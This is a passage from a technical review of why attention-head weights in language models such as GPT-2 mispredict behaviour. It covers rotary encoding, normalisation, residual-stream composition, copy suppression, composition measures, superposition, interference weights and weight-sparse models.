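*IMU-1* (2026), a report on a small language model of the same name, describes a simpler version with a separate divisor for each head and a single learned gain. Its stated purpose is to stop queries and keys from growing during training until the softmax saturates. If the gain is positive, the ordinary product of W_Q and W_K still gives attention scores the right sign before any rotation, but it doesn't reliably rank the keys. Karbevski and Mijoski say that many leading models use some form of query-key normalisation. Methods developed on GPT-2, which has none, may therefore need changes before they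 apply to current models.

### Rotary position encoding

Instead of position embeddings like GPT-2's, most modern language models use rotary position encoding, as Kim and colleagues note. It leaves the stream alone and rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. When we take the dot product, only the difference between the two angles matters, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens:

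```
score = x_q^T W_Q^T R(distance) W_K x_k / sqrt(d_head)
```

The head now has a separate QK matrix for each distance between tokens, and the usual product W_Q^T W_K is only the one for distance zero.

The rotation R divides the head's dimensions into pairs and turns each pair at its own frequency. If the query and key point the same way within a pair, the pair adds the product of their lengths times cos(distance × frequency) to the unscaled score. If they don't, the angle between them shifts the cosine, so the pair's contribution may be largest at a distance other than zero.

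Suppose a token's query and key agree in two pairs. One turns by 1 radian per token and contributes 3 at distance zero, and the other turns by 0.01 radians and contributes 2. The token gives an identical copy of itself these scores at different distances, before scaling:

| Distance | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pair | 3.00 | 1.62 | -2.97 | 2.88 | -0.07 |
| Slow pair | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | -1.98 |
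| Total | 5.00 | 3.62 | -0.97 | 4.88 | -2.05 |

The head strongly favours a copy six tokens back and disfavours one three tokens back, with the same weights and the same vectors.

Rotary encoding undermines the eigenvalue analysis more than uneven variance does. If W_Q and W_K are equal, all non-zero eigenvalues of W_Q^T W_K are positive. Without rotation, every token would then give itself and its copies a score of at least zero, whatever the activation covariance. With rotation, the copies can have negative scores, and the eigenvalues at distance zero don't show this. The same limit applies to the symmetry scores reported earlier for Llama and Mistral models, which use rotary encoding. If those scores were computed from W_Q and W_K alone, they describe only the matrix for distance zero.

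The error is avoidable because the frequencies are fixed and known, so one can compute a separate score table for each distance without running the model. Summarising the tables in one number is harder because it requires knowing how far away the relevant tokens are, which depends on the text. For a head that relies on slowly rotating pairs, the plain QK matrix should still be a good approximation over distances short enough that those pairs have barely turned.

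Rotation is unlikely to explain a decline in prediction accuracy with depth. Models normally use the same frequencies in every layer, so rotation would make predictions worse in later layers only if heads there relied more on the fast-rotating pairs of dimensions or attended over longer distances. It also can't explain any failure in GPT-2, which has no rotation.

### Does normalisation matter more in later layers?

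The residual stream tends to grow as each layer adds to it, but growth alone does not affect the order of the keys. If every token's vector becomes five times longer, dividing by σ cancels the change exactly. Normalisation could cause a decline with depth only if the norms of different tokens became more unequal.

There is some indirect evidence that σ, the scale by which normalisation divides each token's values, varies more between tokens in deeper layers. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces normalisation with a function that is nearly linear for moderate values and squashes extreme ones, because trained normalisation layers behave in a similar way. *SCALAR* (2025), summarising that work, says the resemblance is clearest in deeper layers. Dividing by σ is linear for any single token, so the squashing appears only when many tokens are plotted together and those with extreme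 values have a larger σ. A more pronounced curve in deeper layers therefore suggests that σ varies more there, though a few unusual tokens could be responsible.

In Menary and colleagues' main model, by contrast, the 20% range held at every depth. That model did arithmetic, so it is weak evidence about text models. Still, differences of this size would mostly reorder keys whose scores were already close. They couldn't turn a strong match into a strong mismatch, as a clear reversal in late layers would require.

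Normalisation is therefore probably a minor cause of any decline in GPT-2, apart from its effect on the first token. An easy check would be to record each token's σ on ordinary text, divide the predicted scores by it, and see how much the predictions improve in each layer. If the late layers stayed just as unpredictable, the errors would come from the vectors used for the prediction, not from their lengths. The GPT-2 models without LayerNorm allow a second test, since their σ is constant by construction. If predictions get worse with depth in those models too, division by the norm can't be the reason.

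## How much comes from what earlier layers write into the residual stream?

Normalisation only rescales the vectors that a head reads, while earlier layers determine what those vectors contain. A token table is computed as if the head read only token embeddings, but by the late layers each embedding is one term in a long sum. Leaving out the other terms can weaken a prediction or give it the wrong sign.

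### Expanding a late head's score

Take L10H7, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. At each position it reads the normalised sum of 132 terms: a token embedding, a position embedding, and the outputs of 120 earlier heads and ten MLPs. (This leaves out biases.) The score is linear in the query vector and in the key vector, so it splits into one number for every pair of terms:

```
score = sum over a, b of  (x_q,a)^T W_QK x_k,b / (σ_q σ_k sqrt(d_head))
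```

Here x_q,a is term a at the query position and x_k,b is term b at the key position. With 132 terms at each position, there are 132 × 132 = 17,424 pairs. A head in layer 0 has four pairs, and a head in layer 1 has 225. At every depth, the token table includes only the pair with the token embedding on both sides.

The count of 17,424 understates what the table leaves out, because an earlier head's output is a mixture of vectors from other positions. If we removed the MLPs so that we could trace everything back to embeddings, information could pass through each layer in 13 ways, through one of the 12 heads or through none. That gives 13^10, or about 138 billion, routes to L10H7's input on each side of the score. Most of them presumably carry almost nothing, but how much a route carries depends on the attention patterns along it, which depend on the text.

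McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, expanded L10H7's scores in this way for sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and Mary then gives a drink to someone. The next word should be "John". Two heads in layer 9, the name movers L9H6 and L9H9, copy "John" towards the output. L10H7 then attends more to "John" than to "Mary". In the breakdown of this difference, the ten largest pairs all have a name mover on the query side, and the top two have the first MLP on the key side. None of the ten includes the token embedding.

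### The embedding's shrinking share

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to a factor of 4.9. This growth comes from new terms, while the embedding keeps its original length. Normalising a head's input therefore doesn't cancel the effect, as it would if every term grew equally. Relative to the whole vector, the embedding is about a fifth as long at layer 41 as at layer 5. The part of the attention score with the embedding on both the query and key sides shrinks by the square of 4.9, to about 1/24.

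Later heads could make up for this with larger query and key matrices, but these matrices tend to stay about the same size at every depth, while the matrices that write to the stream grow. In GPT-2 XL, the norms of the OV matrices increase at roughly the same rate as the attention layers' outputs. One guess is that because its layers read only normalised vectors, a model can't easily erase an old term exactly, but it can easily outweigh the term by writing something slightly larger.

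The factor of 24 is a rough estimate because it is based only on lengths. A head reads few of the stream's directions, and the embedding may still be prominent in those. Later components can also write more of the embedding or partly cancel it. The norm doesn't grow this way in every model. It rises even faster than exponentially in GPT-2 small, but falls over some layers in several models from EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia.

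McDougall and colleagues found more direct evidence by deleting every token's embedding from GPT-2 small's residual stream just after the first MLP had added its output. On 3,000 documents, the average loss did not increase (3.047 before, 3.044 after). Later layers must therefore be able to get a token's identity from other terms, mainly the first MLP's output. This is why the effective embedding, which includes that output, worked so well for L1H5. The plain token table uses only the token's embedding, which the model can apparently do without after layer 0.

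### Copy suppression

L10H7 shows that even a better embedding may not be enough to predict a head's behaviour from its weights. Given "All's fair in love and", the layers before it make "love" a likely next word. L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

The current token in this example is "and", so a table of tokens would give the score between "and" and "love". What L10H7 uses from the query position, however, is mainly the prediction of "love" that earlier heads have written there. The query side of the table should therefore contain unembedding vectors, which represent predicted tokens, and the key side should contain effective embeddings, which represent the tokens in the text:

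```
W_U W_QK E_eff     in place of     W_E^T W_QK W_E
```

E_eff has one effective embedding per column. If L10H7 suppresses copies, the attention score for each predicted token should be highest when the key is the same token. This is true of 95.72% of the vocabulary. The corresponding effect table, W_U W_OV E_eff, shows which logits fall when the head attends to a token. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit is among the ten that fall most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the".

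The OV prediction also holds on real text. When L10H7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention on OpenWebText, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time. So an OV prediction from the weights can be accurate in the second-to-last layer, if it starts from the right vectors.

With the wrong vectors, the QK table is much less informative. The table below gives the median rank of the matching token among all 50,257 possible keys, for L10H7 and for L3H0, a head in layer 3 that attends to earlier copies of the current token:

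| Query vector | Key vector | L10H7 | L3H0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | Effective embedding | 1 | 1,910 |
| Effective embedding | Effective embedding | 78 | 2 |
| Unembedding | Raw embedding | 166 | 3,491 |
| Effective embedding | Raw embedding | 4,171 | 8,163 |

Raw embeddings make poor keys for both heads. With raw keys, L10H7's median rank is at least 166 for all three kinds of query that McDougall and colleagues tried. Nobody would identify either head from the worst of these tables, though it is still better than a random table, which would have a median rank of about 25,000.

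The right query is the current token for L3H0 and the predicted next token for L10H7. Effective embeddings alone would suggest that both heads match the current token with its copies, L3H0 very precisely and L10H7 loosely. For L10H7, this could predict the opposite of what happens. If the current token has appeared before but the model gives it a low probability of coming next, the table gives the earlier copy a high score, but the head would probably attend to it only weakly. This kind of error probably becomes more common with depth, as more of the residual stream comes to represent the next token.

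### What the 76.9% measures

To find out how much of L10H7's effect is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head writes. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered those tokens' own logits. They compared the model's predictions with the originals using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence was 76.9% smaller than when they replaced the head's whole direct effect with its average, so they say copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect. The figure is 45% when measured by the absolute change in loss instead.

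Neither figure measures how well the weights predict attention, because the test keeps the head's real attention pattern and only filters it. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the pattern using only the unembedding direction of each token in the text, they recovered 25%. They reached 61% by adding the directions of related words and fitting a scale and an offset for every vocabulary token, so the result is no longer a prediction from weights alone.

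The effective embedding is also incomplete on the key side. For the tokens that the head attended to most, keeping only the part of the key along the effective embedding reduced attention by a median of 0.09, compared with an average attention of 0.21. On the query side, the part of the name movers' output perpendicular to the unembedding of "John" contributed slightly more than the part along it, and nobody knows what the perpendicular part represents. So the right table predicts which token L10H7 will attend to far better than it predicts how strongly the head will attend to it.

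### Composition scores

McDougall and colleagues already had a good idea of what L10H7's query contained. For an unfamiliar head, we would first need to find out which earlier components it reads. Elhage and colleagues' weight-based measure of this is the composition score. If W_1 is an earlier head's OV matrix and W_2 is the later head's matrix, arranged so that it acts on what W_1 writes, the score is

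```
composition score = |W_2 W_1| / (|W_1| |W_2|)
```

where |W| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. W_2 is the later head's QK matrix if the earlier output feeds the key, its transpose if it feeds the query, and the later head's OV matrix if it feeds the value.

The score depends heavily on the directions with the largest singular values, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter. Suppose an earlier head writes along one direction with strength 10 and along another with strength 1. One later head reads exactly the weaker direction. Another reads a direction that has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with the stronger one and is perpendicular to the weaker one. Their composition scores are

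```
exact match with the weaker direction:     1 / sqrt(101)          = 0.10
slight overlap with the stronger one:      0.2 * 10 / sqrt(101)   = 0.20
```

The slight overlap scores twice as high as the exact match. If the weaker direction carries a precise signal and the stronger one carries something routine, the scores rank them in the wrong order.

Merullo and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting the earlier head's OV matrix into its 64 singular components and scoring each one separately. They started with connections that experiments on GPT-2 small had already established. In sentences like the one about John and Mary, several "inhibition heads" send the name mover L9H9 information about which name to avoid. One component of the inhibition head L8H6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's components. The other inhibition heads also had a single dominant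 component each. L3H0, which detects repeated tokens and sends this information to the inhibition heads, had two dominant components.

These components affect the model's behaviour. Merullo and colleagues measured how much more attention L9H9 gives to the correct name than to the other one. Deleting the highest-scoring component of one inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, though deleting the one in L7H3 had little effect. A 7–14% reduction is substantial for one of 64 components, but it leaves most of the behaviour intact.

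The method worked for connections to a later head's query or value, but it didn't recover the tested connection to a later head's key. It also needed one known pair of heads and the component that connects them. From there, it could find most of the rest of the circuit without running the model. This is easier than finding a connection without knowing which heads to start with.

### The projection kernel

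The projection kernel, a measure of how much two spaces overlap that Hamm and Lee described in 2008, avoids the problem of unequal singular values by ignoring them. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, apply it to attention heads, comparing the 64-dimensional space that one head writes to with the 64-dimensional space that another reads from. They find the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other, then the next smallest among the perpendicular directions that remain, and so on. The projection kernel is the sum of the squared cosines of these 64 angles:

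```
projection kernel = sum over i of (cos θ_i)^2
```

The score is 64 if the spaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random spaces in GPT-2 small would score about 5.3 (64²/768). In the example above, the score is 1 for the exact match and 0.04 for the slight overlap, so it ranks the two later heads correctly.

In a two-layer model without MLPs, the kernel was high only for the two pairs that connected a previous-token head with the strongest induction head. The composition score was high for only one of these pairs and relatively high for many others. For GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues checked whether high-scoring pairs contained any of 36 heads whose functions are known from the task with names. They summarised the results by the area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores roughly 0.25, because 36 of the 144 heads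 count as correct.

| Measure | Query | Key | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity are general measures of how alike two matrices are. The composition score is close to chance on average. The projection kernel is clearly better, especially for connections to queries and keys, which determine attention. It also scored higher than the composition score on average in two other small models, with 0.268 against 0.141 in BLOOM-560M and 0.251 against 0.190 in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

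This test checks only whether the heads in a pair belong to the known circuit, not whether they are connected to each other, so it is more lenient than it may appear. Several established connections were missing from the 30 highest-scoring pairs of each type. The list of correct heads also comes from a single task, so a high-scoring pair that does something else counts as an error. The method leaves out MLPs, although the first MLP's output was the most important key-side term for L10H7.

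The kernel and the composition score agree closely over all pairs of heads, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations drop to between -0.25 and 0.19. Some of this drop is a statistical artefact, because selecting pairs that are extreme on at least one measure lowers the correlation between the two measures. Even so, the choice of measure largely determines which connections a researcher would look at first.

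### Connections with a sign

Neither measure has a sign, so neither can reveal a reversal. A table of tokens for a pair of heads does have one:

```
E_eff^T W_OV^T W_QK E_eff
```

W_OV belongs to the earlier head and W_QK to the later one. The entry in row i and column j is what the earlier head contributes to the later head's score for token j as a key when it copies token i to the query position. McDougall and colleagues computed this table for the 141 names in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, using the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 as the earlier heads.

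The name that the name mover had copied typically had the highest score of all 141 for L10H7 and the lowest for L11H2. So the weights predict that the same name mover output makes L10H7 attend to "John" and L11H2 avoid it. L11H2 is one of several "backup heads", which do attend less to a name in the running model when the name movers copy it. L10H7 also behaves as predicted. Its preference for the correct name fell to 0.08 when McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' output with output from other sentences.

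The direction of an effect can also depend on the text. Each of Merullo and colleagues' singular components writes along a single line in the residual stream. They replaced the output of the inhibition head L8H10 with points along the line of its dominant component. Moving the output one way made L9H9 avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving it the other way made L9H9 avoid the second. L9H9's weights stayed the same, but the sign of one number written by an earlier head determined which name it preferred. Analysing the weights can identify this line, but not where the earlier head's output will fall on it for a given text.

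### A feature whose token weights look random

Earlier layers can also hide the role of a component that reads the stream directly. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP, trained to produce the same output using many units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. We can try to predict what activates a feature by multiplying the vector it reads with by every token's embedding, much as we would for a head. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) did this for a layer-20 feature in the language model Gemma-2-2B that responds to "all" and its variants. The highest-scoring tokens were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates the feature.

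A feature in layer 18 largely resolves the puzzle. It connects very strongly to the layer-20 feature, and its highest-scoring tokens include "All", "all" and "ALL". In the prompt "The team completed all", it contributes 8.03 to the layer-20 feature's activation. The embedding of "all" contributes slightly more, 8.91, so the direct route that produced the misleading list also matters. Most likely, "Penh" has a larger direct effect than "all" but doesn't activate the layer-18 feature, so the layer-20 feature stays below its threshold. The table gives each token's direct effect correctly, but its ranking is misleading because the feature needs both contributions.

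Golimblevskaia and colleagues turned this into a method that works from early layers to late ones. Each feature inherits candidate tokens from the earlier features most strongly connected to it, and they then run the model to check whether each candidate activates the feature. The check is necessary because many strong connections are irrelevant, probably because of interference between features. With this check, the method found descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B.

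In Gemma and Llama, the share drops in the middle layers and partly recovers later, while GPT-2 has no such drop. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that rotary position encoding is responsible, since GPT-2 doesn't use it. But the rotation is normally the same in every layer, so it can't explain the drop by itself. They also report that most features in Gemma's layer 12, the hardest to interpret from weights, respond only in very specific contexts. Their activation must depend on what heads have brought from other positions, which no list of single tokens could describe. These are MLP features, so the same pattern might not hold for attention heads.

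### Weakening and reversal

Token tables probably become less accurate with depth mainly because of what earlier layers write into the residual stream. As depth increases, the tables miss more terms, the embedding's share shrinks, and the query may come to represent a different token from the one in the text. For L10H7, changing the vectors on both sides moves the matching token from a median rank of 4,171 to first place, without changing the head's weights.

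Earlier layers can also reverse a prediction in two ways. The first is to change only the query or only the key. Suppose a head's QK matrix is the identity and a token's embedding e has length one. The token table gives the token a score of 1 with an earlier copy of itself. If an earlier head writes -3e at the query position, the query becomes -2e and the score becomes -2. If it wrote -3e at both positions, the sign changes would cancel and the score would be 4. The inhibition heads have an effect on L9H9 similar to the query-only case.

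Earlier layers can also change a head's scores when they change the query and key inputs identically. For example, if a QK matrix has 3 and -1 on its diagonal, a token with the embedding (1, 1) has a score with itself of 3 - 1, or 2. If the first MLP adds (0, 1), which lies along the direction with the negative eigenvalue, the vector becomes (1, 2) and the score becomes 3 - 4, or -1. If the MLP did this for most tokens, by amounts that varied from token to token, it would also change the activation covariance S, which could change the sign of tr(W_QK S).

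The evidence for reversal comes from a few heads in GPT-2 small, mostly on sentences with two names. It shows that the sign of a late head's preference can depend on an earlier head's output, but not that late heads on average do the opposite of what their weights predict. An average reversal would require earlier layers to write systematically along directions that oppose each head's plain token table, and nobody has tested whether they do.

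Effective embeddings allow a partial test that needs little computation, because we can compute them from the weights. For each head, we could compare the sign of self-preference predicted from raw embeddings with the sign predicted from effective embeddings. If only the second matches the head's behaviour on text, the first MLP is enough to explain the reversal. If both are wrong, the cause probably lies in later layers or in information that heads have brought from other positions.

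## How much comes from superposition and interference?

A score table can mislead even when it uses the exact vectors a head receives. All its entries come from one low-rank matrix, so training can't adjust them independently, and some are only side effects of others. These side effects come from superposition. A model appears to represent far more features (properties of the text, such as "inside a quotation") than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap.

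"Superposition" can also mean that a model divides one behaviour among several heads. This is separate from overlap between features, which can affect a head that shares its task with no other. Overlapping features put meaningless entries in a head's tables, but when heads share a behaviour, each head's tables can be accurate and still describe only part of it.

### Three features in two dimensions

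Suppose a head has a head dimension of 2 and should match each of three features with itself. In the ideal score table, every match scores 1 and every other pair scores 0. That table has rank 3, but this head's table can have rank 2 at most. The head must therefore either give up a match or give some unrelated pairs a non-zero score. If it keeps all three matches, the smallest errors come from placing the features 120 degrees apart:

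| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1 | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| Query 2 | -0.5 | 1 | -0.5 |
| Query 3 | -0.5 | -0.5 | 1 |

The scores of -0.5 serve no purpose, but they do little harm as long as each key contains only one feature, because the matching key still scores highest. They matter more when features occur together. If a key contains feature 1 with strength 1 and feature 2 with strength 3, its score for query 1 is 1 - 1.5 = -0.5, even though it contains the feature the head should match.

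*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes alternating interference, which occurs when only one of two features is present, from simultaneous interference, which occurs when both are. If two unrelated features each occur in one token in 1,000, about one token in 500 contains exactly one of them, but only one in a million contains both. Toy models tolerate a lot of alternating interference and seem to avoid the simultaneous kind, so superposition suits rare features best.

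More generally, suppose a table covers n features, has rank r and gives every match a score of 1. The typical size of the other scores (their root mean square) is then at least

```
sqrt((n/r - 1) / (n - 1))
```

With three features and rank 2, this is 0.5, as in the example. With 10,000 features and GPT-2 small's head dimension of 64, it is about 0.125. That is small compared with a match, but each query feature has 9,999 unrelated keys. If their scores follow a bell curve, the highest will be nearly 0.5, which would outrank a real connection with a score of 0.3. A list of a head's highest-scoring pairs can therefore mix real connections with accidental ones.

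Trained heads may mix features less than this. Franco and colleagues gave toy heads more pairs of features to match than the heads had dimensions, for example 20 features with a head dimension of 5. Most singular vectors still corresponded to one feature, and the overlap was mainly in the weakest vector, though they call this result preliminary. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), a toy head's attention depends on two hidden variables. When the head had too few dimensions to represent both separately, it represented them in shared dimensions, which created scores between the two variables. It is not known how often this happens in real models. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that a model can also reduce interference by dividing the matches among several heads, unless the heads become so small that their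 low rank is itself a problem.

### A one-layer model without normalisation

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied these side effects in a toy network that imitated a larger, sparser one, so they knew which connections were real. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, then looked for them in a transformer trained on English text and code. This transformer has one layer with four heads, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and no normalisation or biases, so depth and normalisation can't explain any mismatch between its weights and its behaviour.

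They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out the matrices that connect tokens, positions, features and logits. Each entry in the resulting matrices is a virtual weight, which gives either one unit's direct effect on another or the attention score between two tokens or positions. This expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million virtual weights, of which about 105 million are attention scores. The expanded model makes the same predictions as the original if the transcoder's error is added back.

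Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. To find such weights, they used two measures. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's predictions would change without the weight, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that affects the logit of token j, it is

```
effectiveness = 1/2 * w^2 * average of (s^2 * p_j * (1 - p_j))
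```

where s is the activity of the weight's source and p_j is the probability that the model gives token j. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect. With s equal to 1, a weight of 4 to a token with a probability of 0.00001 has an effectiveness of 0.00008. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, a thousand times as much.

A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in loss from removing it, so a weight that harms the model's predictions has negative helpfulness. Measuring the sign takes a lot of text because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others.

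The clearest case of interference comes from the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because other parts of the model outweigh it, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second. These weights connect a token directly to a logit, so an imperfect transcoder can't explain the interference.

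The weights of a feature that responds to newlines, mostly in blocks of code, are misleading in a different way. Its largest positive weights come from positions, which suggests that it depends on where a token is in the text. But the same positions also affect it through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel. Its strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens, although it responds weakly to some of them. The signal that activates it comes through attention, from code such as "public" and ");". Newlines and other whitespace receive similar amounts of this signal, but it takes much more to activate the feature on other whitespace because of the negative weights.

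Those negative weights are among the feature's most helpful, so they aren't interference. They are misleading only when considered without the attention route. By contrast, the weight from "IN" to "utions" would remain useless however much one knew about the rest of the model.

Large weights are sometimes the right ones to look at. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are very helpful. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens that don't fit Chinese text, such as " European". Ranking the weights by effectiveness hardly changes the list. But a feature for word endings in French and other European languages has its largest weights to Arabic-script tokens. Ranking by effectiveness moves these down, though some harmful weights stay near the top.

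### How common is interference?

Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights at every size across the whole model, but effectiveness separates them better than size does. The least effective weights make almost no difference to the loss, those in the middle are a mixture, and the most effective are all helpful. Within each type of weight, the most effective helpful one is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This is expected because training pushes strongly against a harmful weight that often affects the output, and only weakly against one that rarely does.

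Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss from 3.38 nats (units based on natural logarithms) by only about 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Choosing which weights to remove by their size gave much worse results at every level. Even with 85% removed, about 50 million of the 331 million virtual weights remain, 17 times as many as the original model has parameters. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original number of parameters, badly hurt performance. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference isn't enough to make the model readable, and that researchers need better units than tokens and transcoder features.

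The results also show that weights can mislead, even in sign, when neither depth nor normalisation is involved. The positive weight from "IN" to "utions" does raise the logit for "utions", but it would be wrong to conclude that the model has learned to predict "utions" after "IN". Likewise, an attention score between two tokens that never occur in the same text can be correct and still not help explain what the head does.

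Turner and colleagues report the same general patterns for attention-score weights, which tend to be less effective than weights that act directly on logits. They judged these weights by their effect on the model's predictions and didn't test whether the score tables predict attention. The study therefore shows that interference exists and that large weights can be useless, but not how often predictions about a head's attention are wrong.

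### One behaviour, several heads

Researchers at Anthropic proposed attention-head superposition in 2023 based on a toy model, but according to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), they later decided the model wasn't quite an example of it. The model had to learn skip-trigrams that share a token, like "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", which a single head confuses. In a simpler version with two heads, one made the prediction and the other cancelled it unless the shared token was present, so the heads seem to have separate tasks rather than share one.

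A better example is a later toy model with one layer and two heads. Its answer depends on which two numbers from 1 to 4 appear in the text, in any order. Each head attends to only one of the two numbers, whichever is earlier in that head's priority order. The order is 2, 3, 4, 1 for the first head and 1, 4, 3, 2 for the second, so together they always attend to both numbers.

Suppose the numbers are 3 and 4. The first head attends to 3. It would have attended to 2 if 2 had been present, so it raises only the answers for 3 paired with 1, 3 or 4. The second head attends to 4 and raises the answers for 4 paired with 2, 3 or 4. The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads raise. Each head's tables would correctly show its preferences and effects, but someone who studied that head alone would conclude that it often promotes wrong answers. A single head can also solve this task if its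 head dimension is at least 4, so a model doesn't have to split the task between heads.

Larger models also show evidence of behaviours shared between heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained 100,000 features to reproduce what one layer of an 18-layer model does. Each feature moves information between positions using its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns. When they limited each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens. They also found that heads in different layers share representations. One set of features trained on layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate sets.

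Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat these results like remarks at a lab meeting, but other work suggests the same thing. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature for questions that begin with "Which". Several heads in the same layer compute this feature together by moving information from "Which" to later positions. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), about 25% of the learned units of attention involve more than one head. If that figure is typical, most units still belong to a single head.

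When several heads share a behaviour, a conclusion about one head's role can be the reverse of the truth. Some of the features that Jermyn and colleagues found add one attention pattern and subtract another, for example attending positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. A head can therefore seem to do the opposite of the behaviour it contributes to, because another head supplies the larger, positive part. Sharing can't reverse a prediction of the head's own attention, because its scores depend only on its own QK matrix and inputs.

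### Models with less superposition

If superposition makes weights hard to interpret, a model with less superposition should have weights that are easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by training models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Each component then connects to few others, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many dimensions.

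One circuit predicts whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. The first MLP writes one signal that is positive for both kinds of opening mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key, and its query is always positive, so it attends to the opening mark. It then copies the second signal, which determines the closing mark. The attention score depends on only one of the head's dimensions, so the score's sign is easy to work out from the weights. The circuit uses nine of its components' 41 connections to the rest of the network.

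Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a bracket signal over the earlier text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model did make these mistakes, as did ordinary (dense) models of similar ability. The prediction is impressive, but they used examples of the task to find the circuit and doubt that anyone could trace it easily without such examples.

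To measure the benefit, they deleted as many components as possible from each model while keeping its performance on a task. What remained was about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense ones. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, broadly reproduced this but found that the deletions can change how the model works. In one task, the model chooses "he" or "she" to match a name. One head attends strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the reduced circuit. Drori also found a circuit of about 30 components that solved a nonsense task, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones, with over 95% accuracy. Drori attributes these problems to the deletion method rather than sparse training, but the 16-fold figure might still exaggerate how simple the models are.

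Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this problem by studying one weight at a time in the full model. They removed a weight, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule counted as good only if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule worked reliably on new text.

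| Model | Weights | Share of non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' model | sparse | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | dense | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sixfold difference supports the idea that superposition makes individual weights hard to interpret. Most non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable rule. Even among the weights that affect the loss most, only about a quarter have one. Some of these failures occur because the rules are too simple. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored -0.98, far below the threshold of 0.75, when its rule could use only the current token, but 0.83 when the rule could also use the previous eight tokens.

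These results bear only indirectly on attention. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled MLP weights, and their rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. Sparse training reduces superposition, but it also reduces the number of earlier components that each head reads, which makes composition easier to trace. It doesn't remove superposition completely. Gao and colleagues found that concepts in their sparse models were often still spread over several neurons or stream dimensions. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* presents weight sparsity as a sure way to avoid interference weights, but only if one treats those units as the features. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability.

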